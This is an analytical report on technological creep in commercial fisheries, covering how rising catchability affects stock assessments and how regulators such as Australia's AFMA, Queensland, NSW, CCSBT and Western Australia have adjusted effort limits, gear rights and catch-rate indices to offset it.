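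The formula cannot describe how a single fleet improves. If catchability grew at the ten-year rate of 4.3% a year in each of five decades, it would rise eightfold, but the 50-year rate gives only a 2.5-fold rise. Unless the long and short studies covered very different fisheries, the short ones must overstate the normal pace, or the long ones understate it, or both.

Palomares and Pauly argue that short studies give high estimates of creep because researchers usually make them when an effective new technology has just arrived and needs to be corrected for. The GPS study fits this description. The Australian fleet gained 9.6% from GPS and plotters in about four years, or about 2.3% a year. But a fleet can adopt GPS only once, and the full 12% gain spread over 20 years comes to less than 0.6% a year, so projecting the early rate forward would be a mistake. Treating 0.6% as the fleet's total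 creep would also be a mistake, since the boats would have adopted other improvements during those 20 years.

Scherrer and Galbraith (2020) criticize the long studies in *The risk of underestimating long-term fisheries creep*. According to Hoyle, they object that long-term analyses tend to omit some kinds of progress, particularly new technology on existing boats and the accumulation of knowledge. The boat-identifier method has this flaw. A long study may therefore report slow creep because it measured only part of the creep.

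The Norwegian lobster fishery supports both arguments. In the experiment by Kleiven and colleagues, the newest trap design caught four times as many lobsters as the oldest. Spread over the 91 years from 1928 to 2019, that is about 1.5% a year, close to the 1.4% the formula gives for a study of that length. This figure includes only improvements to the traps, so the full rate was probably higher. Most of the gain came with the second chamber, which raised the catch from 0.28 to 0.75 lobsters per trap. If the fleet took about 20 years to switch, a study of only those years would have found creep of about 5% a year.

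Creep may also have accelerated. A study reaching back a century would then include slow early decades and find a lower average rate than a recent study, and both could be accurate. Hoyle thinks modern communications may have raised the rate in fishing. But research on other industries points more towards a steady pace. Farmer and Lafond (2016), whom Hoyle cites, studied 53 technologies and found that progress fluctuates around a constant exponential rate. Fishing differs in some ways, because fish can become warier, but there is no obvious reason why its technology should improve more slowly when measured over a longer period.

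Hoyle accepts that studies of single technologies exaggerate long-run creep and that long studies miss some of it, so the true long-run rate for many fleets probably lies between the formula's values for short and long periods. The 1.3% for a century is better used as a cautious minimum than as a best estimate, because most of what the long studies omit would raise it. A regulator has little basis for a more exact figure without a survey or good records from the specific fishery.

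### What small differences do to a stock estimate

To allow for creep in a series of catch rates, analysts divide each year's figure by the accumulated gain since the series began:

adjusted CPUE = observed CPUE ÷ (1 + c)ⁿ

Here c is the assumed annual rate and n is the number of years since the start. Because the gain compounds, an annual rate too small to notice can produce a large increase over decades. Hoyle calculates that creep of 0.5% a year between 1979 and 2023 adds about 25% to effective effort, while 1.5% adds about 93%. After three years, effective effort under the two rates differs by only about 3%, which would be too small to detect given the normal variation in catches.

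Creep has a large effect on real assessments. When scientists assessed Indian Ocean bigeye tuna in 2022, they tested what would happen if longline catchability had risen by 1% a year. The adjustment lowered the longline index, the series of catch rates they use to follow the stock, by 33%. The estimated depletion level, which usually means the remaining biomass as a percentage of what would exist without fishing, fell from 27% to 17%, so the estimated stock was more than a third smaller than without the adjustment. In a similar test for yellowfin a year earlier, 1% creep lowered catch rates at the end of the series by 40–50%.

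Including creep can also push an assessment model towards results that make no biological sense. Hoyle warns that this doesn't prove the creep estimate wrong, because the error may be in another assumption, such as how well the stock reproduces when it is small. This is reasonable, but it also means that a poor fit is weak evidence about the right rate of creep. Hoyle recommends running each assessment with a range of rates, from low to high, and notes that 0% is rarely plausible. Creep allowances are still uncommon in the final tuna assessments that managers use.

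Under an effort limit, the assumed rate also determines how quickly the regulator has to cut the permitted effort. *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections* (Scherrer and Galbraith, 2020) simulates a regulator who knows catchability exactly and lowers the effort target every year as catchability rises. It assumes creep of 5% a year, at which the permitted effort has to halve about every 14 years. At 3.2% it would have to halve about every 22 years, and at 1.3% about every 54. Where regulation in the model is weak, better technology keeps fishing profitable and temporarily steadies the global catch while the stocks continue to shrink. A regulator who waited for catches to fall before correcting for creep would therefore act late.

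## Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery: fifty years of corrections

The Northern Prawn Fishery covers about 780,000 square kilometres off Australia's tropical coast, although trawlers work only about 11% of that area. Boats fish for banana prawns, whose numbers depend heavily on the monsoon rains, in the first season of the year and for tiger prawns in the second. Regulators have restricted the fleet's boats, engines, nets and seasons rather than its overall catch. Robins and colleagues measured the gains from GPS and plotters in this fleet. Since the early 2000s, scientists have also estimated how fast its fishing power is rising, to allow for the increase when they assess the stocks.

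### From boats to engines to nets

The fleet grew rapidly in the 1970s. In 1981, the peak year, more than 250 vessels spent a total of over 40,000 days fishing, according to *Moreton Bay Bug*, a WhichFish seafood risk assessment. Regulators limited the number of licences, which stood at 302 in 1985 (Jarrett, Knuckey and colleagues, 2023, *NPF Tiger Prawn Fishery Adaptation Strategy Workshop Report*). As in British Columbia, owners could still use bigger boats, so from 1985 regulators also limited a combined measure of hull size and engine power. In 1987 they banned towing four nets at once, as most trawlers then did, and the fleet switched to two.

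Owners could still use longer nets, and economists who studied the catches of individual boats between 1990 and 2000 found that owners had done so to make up for the limits on hulls and engines. The economists measured each boat's technical efficiency, which is how close its catch of banana prawns came to the most it could have caught with the same inputs. Efficiency was higher on boats with larger hulls and engines and lower on boats with longer nets, probably because some owners fitted more net than their engines could tow well. Efficiency fell over the decade as the regulator tightened the limits, even though they were meant to make the fishery more efficient.

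In November 1999, the Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA), the federal regulator, amended its rules to replace hull and engine units with rights to a length of headrope, the rope along the top of a net's mouth (AFMA, 1999). Under AFMA's *Northern Prawn Fishery Management Plan 1995* (1995), as amended, an owner received one gear right for each old unit, and each right allowed 10 cm of headrope. A boat with 400 units was therefore allowed 40 metres of headrope. Boats with fewer than 300 units received enough temporary rights to reach 300, but these expired after two years.

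The next amendment, AFMA's *Northern Prawn Fishery Management Amendment Plan 2001 (No. NPF 03)*, made it easier to tighten the limit. AFMA could now set a total headrope length for the fishery and divide it by the number of rights to get the length per right. Lowering the total would shrink every owner's allowance by the same percentage without cancelling anyone's rights. Before setting the total, AFMA only had to consult the fishery's advisory committee and invite comments.

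AFMA made several such cuts. According to AFMA's *Oct 2025 NORMAC Minutes* (2025), reductions between 2000 and 2004 removed about 65% of the gear and 45 vessels, and the fleet adjusted to each change within six to nine months. The 65% may be a sum of successive cuts, which would overstate the total, since two 25% cuts remove 44% of the gear, not 50%. AFMA cut the rights by 25% in 2005. The government then paid for a buyback, and the number of licences fell from 132 in 2000 to 52 by 2007.

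The legal texts record how much net was still allowed after these changes. The figures for 2021 come from AFMA's *Northern Prawn Fishery Management (Fishing Capacity) Determination 2021* (2021), which gave boats with four nets a shorter allowance. The number of rights in 2021 is the total net length divided by the length per right.

| Year and gear | Number of rights | Headrope per right | Total headrope |
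|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 plan | Up to 53,844 | 10 cm | 5,384 m |
| 2021, two nets | About 35,500 | 9 cm | 3,193 m |
| 2021, four nets | About 35,500 | 8.1 cm | 2,873 m |

About a third of the rights were gone by 2021, probably because the buyback retired them along with the boats. But AFMA must have raised the length of net each remaining right allowed, because it was at most 7.5 cm after the 2005 cut and later reached 9 cm. The total length allowed for boats with two nets was at most 21% lower in 2021 than after the 2005 cut, while the number of boats had fallen by about 40%, so the remaining boats had more net each on average.

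### How the fishing power model works

Headrope length is only a rough measure of how much pressure a boat puts on the prawns, because it leaves out gains from stronger engines and better navigation. *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series* (Parker, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the four-step model that scientists use to estimate these gains.

1. Analysts fit a regression to the logbooks that relates a boat's daily catch to the year, place, date and depth, and to the boat's own features, such as its hull, navigation equipment and fishing gear. The catch is the weight of tiger prawns plus half the weight of endeavour prawns, which boats catch alongside them.
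2. They use the fitted model to predict what a standard vessel would have caught.
3. They divide the actual fleet's catch rate by the standard vessel's, weighting each boat by its effort, to get the fleet's fishing power for the year.
4. They express every year's fishing power relative to 1993, which has the value 1, and pass the series to the stock assessment.

The assessment multiplies nominal effort by this series to calculate fishing mortality. For some species, it also divides the catch rate by the series to track the size of the stock. If fishing power were 1.5 in a later year, 6,000 boat-days would count as 9,000 boat-days at 1993 fishing power, and a catch of 300 kg a day would count as 200 kg a day.

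In practice, the analysts carry out the second step by changing only the year, to 1984, and keeping the boats, gear and locations as recorded, rather than replacing the real boats with a standard one. The model then predicts what each boat would have caught from the prawns available in 1984. Parker and colleagues could not find a clear explanation for this choice, but a conventional calculation gave them the same results.

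A more serious problem is that the regression cannot estimate the effect of every improvement, because boats in this fleet usually adopt a new device within about three years of each other. For some variables, the modellers therefore chose the size of the effect in advance and subtracted it from the catch before fitting the rest. They set the combined effect of autopilots, radar and early echosounders in consultation with the industry.

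The modellers took the largest of these fixed adjustments from an engineering model of trawling. The model calculates swept area, the area of seabed a boat's nets cover in a given time, from inputs that include engine power, propeller size, the number of nets and the thickness of the netting. Owners report these details in annual gear surveys. Swept area does not depend on how many prawns were caught, so the modellers can estimate this part of fishing power without separating it from changes in the stock.

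The other fixed values are harder to defend. In the model, a boat gets the same benefit from radar today as it did decades ago, although the advantage has probably faded. When its developers estimated the effects from the catch data instead, the results varied widely, but fishing power always came out lower than with the fixed values. The model's estimates may therefore be too high. They are also slow to reflect new equipment, because owners take time to report it and the analysts leave the latest two years out of the fitting.

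### A sixfold increase

Subject to these reservations, the model's estimate of fishing power rose about sixfold between 1970 and 2021, or 3.6% a year. That is close to the average of 3.2% that Eigaard and colleagues found across many studies, and well above the 1.9% that Palomares and Pauly's formula gives for a 50-year study. Over the same period, the swept area index rose by a factor of 2.86, and all the fixed adjustments together, including swept area, rose by a factor of 4.86. Because the effects multiply, dividing 4.86 by 2.86 gives the contribution of the other fixed adjustments, and dividing the total rise by 4.86 gives the contribution of everything else in the model.

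| Source of the increase, 1970–2021 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Swept area | 2.86 |
| Other fixed adjustments, mainly trawling hours and early electronics | 1.70 |
| Effects that the regression estimated, such as navigation, hull type and location | About 1.2 |
| All together | About 6 |

These factors are a better guide than the review's percentages, because one passage attributes about 70% of the increase to the fixed adjustments and another attributes about 80%.

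Better technology explains only part of the sixfold rise. Trawling hours per day increased by nearly half, mostly before 1980. The longer hours count as creep only because the model measures catch per day. Part of the smallest factor comes from boats spending more of their time in the Vanderlins, an area in the Gulf of Carpentaria with high catch rates. The hatches that let turtles and unwanted fish escape from the nets lowered fishing power by about 1%.

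Since 2008, swept area has risen by 32%, or about 2.2% a year, even though AFMA limits net length. Owners have switched from two nets to four and fitted thinner netting, which creates less drag. They have also bought stronger engines. Average engine power rose from 378 kilowatts in 2008 to 450 in 2022, and the maximum in the fleet rose from 495 to 691. In the 1990s, AFMA and its predecessors had limited engines instead, and owners had added net.

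### From two nets to four

By 2005, owners wanted to tow four nets again to save money. Four small nets contain less netting than two large ones with the same total headrope, so they are easier to pull. The ban on four nets wasted fuel, but lifting it without any adjustment would have increased the pressure on the prawns. AFMA therefore commissioned Sterling and colleagues to calculate how much shorter the headrope would have to be with four nets to keep fishing effort the same. Parker and colleagues reproduce the summary of that study.

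Sterling and colleagues used the engineering model to predict how the catch of each boat in the 2004 fleet would change if its owner replaced two nets with four of the same total length. The four nets would have less drag, and the change in catch depended on how skippers used that reduction. If they kept the engine at the same power, the boat would go faster or spread its nets wider, and a typical boat would catch 19–26% more with suitable gear. If they kept to the same speed, a typical boat would catch 10–16% more and use less power.

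Shortening nets by 20% offsets a 25% gain (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) only if the catch falls in proportion to the length of the net. A boat with the same engine can tow a shorter net faster and stretch it wider, which recovers part of the loss, so the cut has to be much larger.

| | Constant engine power | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted gain from four nets | 19–26% | 10–16% |
| Cut needed if catch falls in proportion to net length | 16–21% | 9–14% |
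| Cut needed if no owner buys extra rights and boats adjust how they tow | 32–51% | 10–18% |

The figures for constant power imply that shortening a net by 10% would reduce the catch by only about 3–5%. Trade in rights would change the result again. If some owners sold their rights to others, the remaining boats could keep their nets long and would have less reason to tow faster. Sterling and colleagues gave no figure for that case because they could not predict how much trade there would be.

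The industry argued for no cut. Many in it believed that earlier gear reductions had already left boats towing small, tightly stretched nets as fast as they could, so four nets would catch no more than two. Sterling and colleagues accepted this was possible and suggested checking it against speeds recorded by satellite tracking. The defensible cut therefore ranged from 0% to 51%, depending on towing behaviour that nobody had yet measured.

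AFMA amended the plan in July 2006, apparently so that it could set a separate length for each arrangement of nets. By the 2021 determination, the cut in length for four nets was 10%, which would offset a gain of about 11% if catch fell in proportion to length. An 11% gain is near the bottom of the range predicted for constant speed. If the true gain was 19–26%, a boat that switched to four nets would still have gained about 7–13% after the cut.

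Nearly every owner converted to four nets. Four-net boats made up 28% of the fleet in 2008 and 96% in 2021, when only two boats still towed two nets. Parker and colleagues found that engine power and trawling speed had both changed, so neither assumption had held, and they think the gain was probably larger than Sterling and colleagues predicted. In the gear surveys, boats with four nets had a swept area 56% larger than boats with two.

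The 56% isn't a fair estimate of what the extra nets did. If it were, the switch alone would have raised the fleet's average swept area by about 33% between 2008 and 2021. The actual rise was 32%, which would leave nothing for stronger engines and thinner netting, which Parker and colleagues also consider important. Boats with four nets probably had more of these other improvements too. The predicted gains of 10–26% would account for a rise of 7–16%, so the switch's true contribution could lie anywhere from 7% to 33%. A correction calculated for one change in gear did not cover the other changes that owners made at the same time.

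### What the corrections achieved

Between 1981 and 2016, fishing days fell from more than 40,000 a year to about 7,500 (roughly 81%). If fishing power grew by 3.6% a year over those 35 years, each day in 2016 was worth about 3.4 days in 1981, and effective effort fell by only about 36%. This figure is rough because the days include fishing for banana prawns, while the model covers tiger prawns. The true fall was probably larger, since some of the gains in fishing power came in the 1970s, before effort peaked.

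Fishing days fell nearly entirely because there were fewer boats. The average boat fished about 160 days in 1981 and 144 in 2016. Seasonal closures may have stopped days per boat from rising, but they did not reduce them much. About 170 of the 250 licences that disappeared between 1985 and 2007 had gone by 2000, before any limit on net length. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the overall reduction to voluntary buybacks, restructuring within the industry and compulsory acquisition. The gear cuts of the early 2000s removed about 45 vessels, which leaves about 35 for the final buyback.

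This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the net limits. They worked partly by making it unprofitable to keep so many boats, and the buyback also reduced the number of boats, using public money. No similar fishery without these measures exists for comparison. Managers used the fishing power estimates to judge how much effort the remaining boats represented. The fishery's harvest strategy uses these estimates to set a total allowable effort for tiger prawns in standardised units. As fishing power rises, the same total allows fewer actual days or less net.

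That correction can reduce effort only to a minimum level that AFMA considers necessary to keep the industry viable. AFMA applies this minimum because the model used to set the total is designed to maximize long-run profit, and without it the results sometimes include drastic short-term cuts. In August 2025, AFMA's governing commission asked scientists to examine whether the minimum was keeping effort on tiger prawns too high.

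The stocks have held up reasonably well. Assessments used in a 2018 review for the fishery's sustainability certificate put both species of tiger prawn above their target levels. By late 2025, every stock was still above the limit below which AFMA would stop fishing for it, but brown tiger prawns had fallen below the level that would produce the largest sustainable catch. The 2025 tiger prawn season was poor, and the industry mostly blamed unusually cold water. The stock assessments also depend on the fishing power series, so an error in it would affect them. The scientists also have doubts about the estimate of basic catchability for grooved tiger prawns, which may be out of date and which they use for brown tiger prawns too.

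Profits have been less secure. The fishery regularly made money in the past, which some in the industry credit to earlier fleet reductions. But AFMA's minutes record large overall losses in recent years. Fewer than 40% of the 41 vessels in an analysis of 2023 data were profitable. Costs had risen while competition from farmed prawns kept prices low, and no correction for fishing power could have prevented either.

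### Why AFMA kept effort limits

AFMA had planned to move the fishery to catch quotas, and World Fishing reported that a final decision was due in June 2012. By September 2014 AFMA had abandoned the plan, according to *Australia's prawn industry applauds decision to scrap quota system management plan* (2014), an Australian news report republished by the trade association VASEP. AFMA had wanted a single quota system for all the fisheries it runs, partly because a standard approach is often cheaper. The prawn industry called the plan "ill conceived" and "unworkable", and AFMA kept its closures and net limits.

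The biology of banana prawns supports the industry's position. Their numbers depend so much on rainfall that a quota set before the season could easily be far too high or too low, while fishing power changes by only a few percent a year. An effort limit therefore suits this stock better than a quota, by the test Squires and colleagues propose. The argument is weaker for tiger prawns, whose numbers vary less and which already have a detailed stock assessment, but the same boats catch both.

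### The cut of 2026

By 2025, AFMA was considering another large reduction in net length. The economist Tom Kompas, who had worked on the earlier study of technical efficiency, had calculated that average profits would be substantially higher with 35 boats than with 52. His analysis assumed that the least profitable boats would leave, and it excluded what the remaining owners would have to pay for the departing boats' rights. Some owners wanted a cut of at least 30%, while others objected that profitable businesses would have to buy back capacity they were already using.

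In November 2025, AFMA decided to cut the headrope value of gear rights by 31% before the 2026 tiger prawn season (AFMA 2025). Its published reasons were mainly economic and did not include rising fishing power. The old lengths stayed in force until 15 June 2026, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's entry for the *Northern Prawn Fishery Management (Fishing Capacity) Determination 2021*.

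If the cut applies equally to all gear, a boat with four nets now gets about 5.6 cm per right instead of 8.1 cm. To keep the same nets, its owner needs 45% more rights. If owners traded rights until every remaining boat had its old nets back, the fishery would have enough headrope for about 36 boats, close to the fleet that Kompas analysed, and swept area would fall by about 31%. But if every boat stayed and towed shorter nets at the same engine power, the relationship in Sterling and colleagues' figures suggests that swept area would fall by only about 11–16%. Those figures describe the 2004 fleet, and today's boats have stronger engines.

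## Ways other regulators corrected for better technology

Few regulators have the gear surveys and boat-by-boat records that scientists use to estimate fishing power in the Northern Prawn Fishery. Elsewhere, most corrections for creep have been simpler, and they differ in which part of the catch equation, C = qEB, they change.

| Correction | What it changes | What the regulator has to know | Example |
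|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly allowance | The estimate of the stock (B) | The average rate of creep | Southern bluefin tuna |
| Weights by vessel | How much each day of effort (E) counts | How much more a large boat catches than a small one | Queensland prawn trawlers |
| Cuts in permitted units | The amount of effort (E) | How far catchability has risen since the last cut | Western Australian lobster pots |
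| Limits on a technique | Catchability (q) itself | Which devices raise it | Tracked buoys in the Indian Ocean |

### A fixed allowance each year

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets a worldwide catch quota for the species. Since 2011 it has based the quota on a management procedure, a formula agreed in advance that turns a few data series into a recommended catch. It adopted this approach after its earlier decision process broke down, partly because of scientific uncertainty.

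One of the series is the catch rate of Japanese longliners. According to Hoyle, CCSBT's scientists have assumed since at least 2005 that creep adds 0.5% a year to this rate. They use the same figure to fit their model to past data, to project the stock forward and in the management procedure. Over 20 years, the allowance lowers the catch rate by about 10%.

A rate fixed in advance saves members from arguing about creep at every quota decision, but it doesn't respond to new technology, and CCSBT's 0.5% a year is low. For longliners, Hoyle proposes testing 0.5% and 1.5% a year for learning and for new equipment on existing boats. Tropical catch rates that don't account for boat turnover need a further 0.5% to 1.5%. Turnover seems to matter little for southern bluefin, so CCSBT's figure matches the lower of Hoyle's two scenarios. If the true rate were 1.5%, the corrected catch rate would still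 overstate the stock by about 22% after 20 years.

The management procedure is partly protected against this error because it also uses two genetic measures that don't depend on how well boats fish. One is the close-kin method described earlier. The other is gene-tagging, in which scientists take tissue from young tuna, release them and look for the same DNA in later catches. Takahashi and Itoh (2025), in *A Check of Operating Model Predictions from the Viewpoint of Implementation*, compared recent data from all three sources with the ranges a 2019 model had predicted. All the data fell within those ranges, so they saw no reason to depart from the procedure. This is reassuring about the procedure as a whole, but it is a weak test of the 0.5% figure, because over six years creep of 0.5% and creep of 1.5% produce catch rates only about 6% apart, which is probably less than their normal variation.

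Scientists could not agree on a rate of technological creep for skipjack tuna in the Indian Ocean. Their 2020 assessment used the catch rates of European purse seiners fishing around floating objects. Some of them thought these catch rates needed no allowance for creep, because the statistical adjustment should already have removed it. They also said that nearly the whole Spanish fleet had used echosounder buoys since 2013 and that the buoys had not improved since about 2014. Boats were also releasing fewer floating objects and using fewer support vessels. A separate index, based on the buoys' echosounder readings, had recently risen in much the same way as the catch rates.

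Others wanted an allowance of at least 1.25% a year, the lowest rate that Kolody had found by comparing purse seiners with longliners. They pointed out that the adjusted catch rates were almost identical to the raw ones, despite decades of new technology, so the adjustment could hardly have removed much creep. They also doubted that catch per set measures the stock, because it leaves out the search for fish, and crews don't set a net until their instruments show something under the raft. And if purse seiners had not improved, Kolody's comparison would mean that longliners had been getting worse for decades, but the same group of scientists had already accepted that longliners might be improving by 1% a year.

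The case for 0% creep rests mainly on what happened after 2013. Even if that case is entirely right, it gives little reason to assume zero creep between 1995, when the proposed allowance began, and 2013. A rate that changed partway through would have fitted both sides' evidence better. Scientists in the western Pacific had tested such a rate for bigeye tuna, with creep of 0.5% a year until 1985 and 2% a year from then until 2007.

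The Indian Ocean scientists instead ran their model with yearly technology allowances of both 0% and 1.25%, and did so again in 2023. By 2019, the higher rate made the catch index about 26% lower than the raw index. Using both rates shows managers how much the disagreement matters but doesn't resolve it. If both versions count equally, the average allowance is about 0.6% a year, half of what one side considered the minimum.

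Other assessments in the same ocean used different rates for purse seiners. The 2021 yellowfin assessment assumed creep of about 3.15% a year, which brought the purse seine trend into line with the longline trend. An index adjusted this way adds little independent information, and a later review recommended leaving it out. The 2022 bigeye assessment assumed no creep in its purse seine index. The rates need not be the same, because the assessments covered different species and ages of fish, but zero is hard to reconcile with Kolody's estimate of 4.1% a year for bigeye.

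### Weights for larger boats

Trawlers on Queensland's east coast catch prawns, scallops and flat lobsters known locally as bugs. When the state gave each owner a tradeable allowance of fishing days in 2001, it had to stop owners of large boats from buying small boats' days and using them to catch more. So it converted the days into effort units. The Queensland Government's *ECTF General Effort Review 2004* (2004) lists how many units a boat uses per day of fishing, which depends on its hull units, a measure of the volume below deck.

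| Size of boat (hull units) | Effort units used per day |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 24 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 62 |

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, worked out the relationship by comparing boats' catch rates with their features. The charge rises more slowly than hull size because a boat twice as large does not catch twice as much. If the owner of a 70-unit boat buys units from the owner of a 20-unit boat, each day the larger boat fishes uses up about 2.6 of the smaller boat's days.

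These weights compare boats of different sizes, but much of the creep comes from the same boat getting better over time. Two boats that each have 40 hull units both use 40 effort units a day, even if one has much better electronics. According to the review, the weights do not cover new technology or changes of engine.

New South Wales, the state to the south, also limits its ocean prawn trawlers in units based on hull size. The NSW Total Allowable Fishing Committee's *Ocean Trawl Fishery Prawns Determination for the 2026/27 Fishing Period* (2026) sets a maximum of 487,800 standardised hull units for the year from May 2026 and makes no allowance for rising fishing power. The limit began in 2019 at 542,000 units, which officials based on twice the average effort between 2009 and 2012, plus 10%, to avoid disruption. The committee cut it by 10% in 2024.

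The fleet used 51% of its allowance in 2024–25, so a correction for creep would have had no effect on how much it fished. If the committee cut the limit by 3% a year, the limit would take about 22 years to fall to the effort the fleet used that season. The committee recommended removing much of the unused effort but left the limit unchanged.

Landings of eastern king prawns averaged about 565 tonnes a year between 2004 and 2022, then rose to 807 and 955 tonnes. Without an up-to-date analysis of catch rates, the committee also could not tell whether there were more prawns or the fleet was fishing them harder. Vessels there don't have to carry satellite tracking, which makes their logbooks harder to check.

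The Vessel Day Scheme applies vessel weights to a much larger fishery. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of Pacific island states, use it to sell owners of purse seiners the right to fish for tuna in their waters by the day. Owners pay more per day for longer vessels, which discourages them from using their days on ever larger ships. But weighting by length doesn't account for better sonar or access to more buoys.

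Hoyle cites two estimates of creep in the region. Tidd and colleagues found that the fishing power of American, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese purse seiners in the western and central Pacific grew by an average of 3.8% a year between 1993 and 2010. Vidal and colleagues found growth of 3% to 6% a year in the waters of the Nauru Agreement countries between 2006 and 2018. At those rates, the same number of fishing days would have produced 43% to 101% more fishing pressure after 12 years. To keep the pressure steady, the countries would have had to cut the days by 30% to 50%.

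Hoyle's own calculations give lower rates. From 2000 to 2018, catchability rose by 2.1% to 3.5% a year for sets on floating objects and by 1.3% to 2.2% a year for sets on free-swimming schools. These figures show only how much faster purse seiners improved than the Japanese pole-and-line boats used as the main baseline. They are also per set, so they leave out any gain from making more sets in a day.

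### Cuts in the number of units

Queensland's weights left out technology, so it added a second correction. Government and industry agreed to start from the 1996 level of effort. The industry would give up 5% of its days, and the government would buy back another 10% of effort. After that, the number of units would fall every year to offset creep. The planners assumed creep of 3% a year, extrapolating mainly from the Northern Prawn Fishery.

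The plan collected units when owners made certain changes, rather than taking 3% from every owner. A licence lost 5% of its units when it changed hands, and 10% of any units sold were forfeited. Owners who replaced a boat had to surrender between 67 and 2,931 units, depending on the size of the new boat.

These charges removed far fewer units than planned. Surrenders from trading fell from almost 35,000 units in 2001 to about 10,500 in 2002, once owners had bought or sold what they needed. Together, the three charges removed about 0.7% of the fishery's units in 2002 and 0.8% in 2003, below both the legal minimum of 1% and the planned 3%. The planners had expected most surrenders to come from boat replacements, but the buyback had just removed 99 licences, and many of those boats had probably been due for replacement. Industry representatives also said the charges discouraged owners from trading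 or replacing boats.

The charges were also badly matched to creep. According to the Queensland Government review, owners could buy new nets and navigation equipment without surrendering anything, but selling units incurred a charge even though nobody's fishing power had changed. The charges may have slowed creep a little, but only by discouraging owners from replacing older boats.

Queensland later measured creep in its own fleet. According to a research proposal from Australia's Fisheries Research and Development Corporation (FRDC), one reason was that the state planned to judge the health of its stocks by comparing each year's catch rate with the 1988–96 average, without allowing for creep. The study found that fishing power grew by 0.2% to 1.6% a year from 1989 to 1999, depending on the part of the fishery. The overall rate was about 1%, a third of the borrowed figure.

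The new estimate also changed whether the plan counted as a success. By the end of 2003, the number of units was 19.4% below the 1996 level, and about three-quarters of this reduction came from the initial cut and the buyback. The reduction met the 17.5% target based on creep of 1% a year, but would have missed the 22.4% target based on creep of 3%. An estimate from the fishery itself is better evidence than one from another fleet, but its data ended in 1999, and the review recommended an update.

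A separate limit for the Great Barrier Reef World Heritage Area used a simpler correction. Boats could use about 70% of the fishery's units inside the area, which would close once they reached that limit. The state cut the limit by 3% in 2002 and again in 2003. These cuts did not depend on how many owners traded units or replaced boats, so they reduced the limit by exactly the planned amount. If creep was 1% a year, the two cuts lowered the permitted fishing pressure by about 4%. But the written agreement covered only the first three years, and the state froze the limit for 2004 while it completed its review. Boats used about 90% of the limit in both 2002 and 2003, so the area never had to close.

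Queensland's plan also required a review if the total number of units fell by 4% or more in each of three consecutive years, or by 6% or more in any one year after the second. This protected owners from sudden losses, but it would have made it hard to cut units fast enough to offset creep much above 4% a year.

In 2021, the state adopted a rule that relies on regular measurement. Under the Queensland Department of Agriculture and Fisheries' *Trawl fishery (northern region) harvest strategy* (2021), the effort limit has to fall in proportion to any increase in fishing power:

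new limit = old limit ÷ (1 + increase in fishing power)

The northern limit started at 418,657 units. A 5% rise in fishing power would lower it to about 398,700. Scientists update their estimate of the annual growth in fishing power with each stock assessment, generally every three years, and managers apply it to the limit in the years between. The estimate is an average over the latest five years, which smooths out errors but delays the response to a sudden improvement. If fishing power jumped by 10% in one year and then stayed level, the average would be only 2% a year, and the limit would take about five years to catch up.

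The limit was very loose at first. Hillcoat and O'Neill (2024), in *An investigation into methods to calculate effort controls in a multi-species fishery*, report that the northern fleet used only 51% of it in 2022. The 2023 limit was 40% lower, far more than a year of creep could justify, but actual effort fell by only 4% because most of the cut removed effort that nobody was using.

Hillcoat and O'Neill also show how hard it is to choose the right starting point when boats catch several species at once. They calculated a limit for each of two regions in 64 ways, varying which species they included and how they counted those caught together. Some results were above the 2024 limits and others below, so even a precise correction for creep would start from an uncertain number.

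Western Australia made much larger cuts in its rock lobster fishery, which has had a fixed number of licences since 1963. Starting in the 1993–94 season, the state reduced the number of pots by 18%, initially for two seasons. That would offset about 20 years of creep at 1% a year, or about seven years at 3%. According to a paper from the Fisheries Department of Western Australia (1993), the fishery's advisory committee wanted to stop the decline in breeding lobsters and improve returns from the market. These published aims did not depend on an estimate of creep.

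A regulator that responds to the state of the stock doesn't have to estimate creep, because a decline in breeding lobsters reflects every source of fishing pressure. But it acts only after the damage has begun. Large, infrequent cuts are also hard on owners. Gould (1995), in *The impact of the new management package on smaller operators*, describes how complaints that the changes unfairly disadvantaged smaller businesses led the department to investigate.

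The next big cuts followed a fall in the number of young lobsters settling near the coast. Western Australian scientists count these lobsters each year to forecast catches three to four years ahead, and in the late 2000s the counts fell to the lowest levels in 40 years of records. The trade site FiskerForum reported that reductions already agreed would still have left the 2008–09 catch at about 8,300 tonnes. The minister wanted about 7,000 tonnes the following season and announced a further 15% cut in permitted units.

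*Decision-support tools for economic optimization of Western Rock Lobster fishery* (Caputi, de Lestang and colleagues, 2014) describes what followed. The last column of the table is the remaining effort multiplied by the change in catch per pot lift (each time a crew hauls up a pot).

| Season | Effort compared with 2007–08 | Catch per pot lift | Approximate catch compared with 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
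| 2007–08 | | 1.1 kg | |
| 2008–09 | −44% | 1.7 kg | −13% |
| 2009–10 | −73% | 2.7 kg | −34% |
| 2010–11 | −71% | 2.3 kg | −39% |

Crews lifted 73% fewer pots in 2009–10, but the catch fell by only about a third. The catch per pot had more than doubled in two seasons, too large an increase to come from creep of a few percent a year. Caputi and colleagues attribute it to the effort cuts, since they had predicted only 1.1 to 1.2 kg per lift if effort had not changed. With fewer pots in the water, more lobsters were left for each one. A regulator who wants to reduce a catch by a third may therefore have to cut effort by much more than a third, even before allowing for better technology.

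The cuts also made the fishery more profitable. Costs were A$44 million lower in the first season and A$91 million lower in the second than if fishing had continued at the 2007–08 level, while revenue was A$30–40 million lower. The number of boats fell by 36% over the two seasons. For 2010–11, the state gave each owner a catch limit within a total of 5,500 tonnes, so owners with better pots were no longer allowed to catch more lobsters.

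### Limits on the technique itself

A regulator can also act directly on catchability by banning or rationing the technology that raises it. To do this, it needs to know which technologies matter, but it doesn't need to estimate the creep rate. The Western Australian Government reminded rock lobster fishers in *Management package for rock lobster fishery to remain unchanged* that they could not tow underwater cameras, because these might make their boats more efficient. A ban like this probably does little harm if few boats already use the device and its main purpose is to find more lobsters.

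Much of the equipment that raises catchability also serves other purposes. Banning radio, or the position signals that let skippers follow competitors, would put crews at risk. Fishers get satellite maps of the ocean through the internet, so a ban on equipment aboard would not stop people ashore from using them. Bans can therefore usually cover only part of technological creep.

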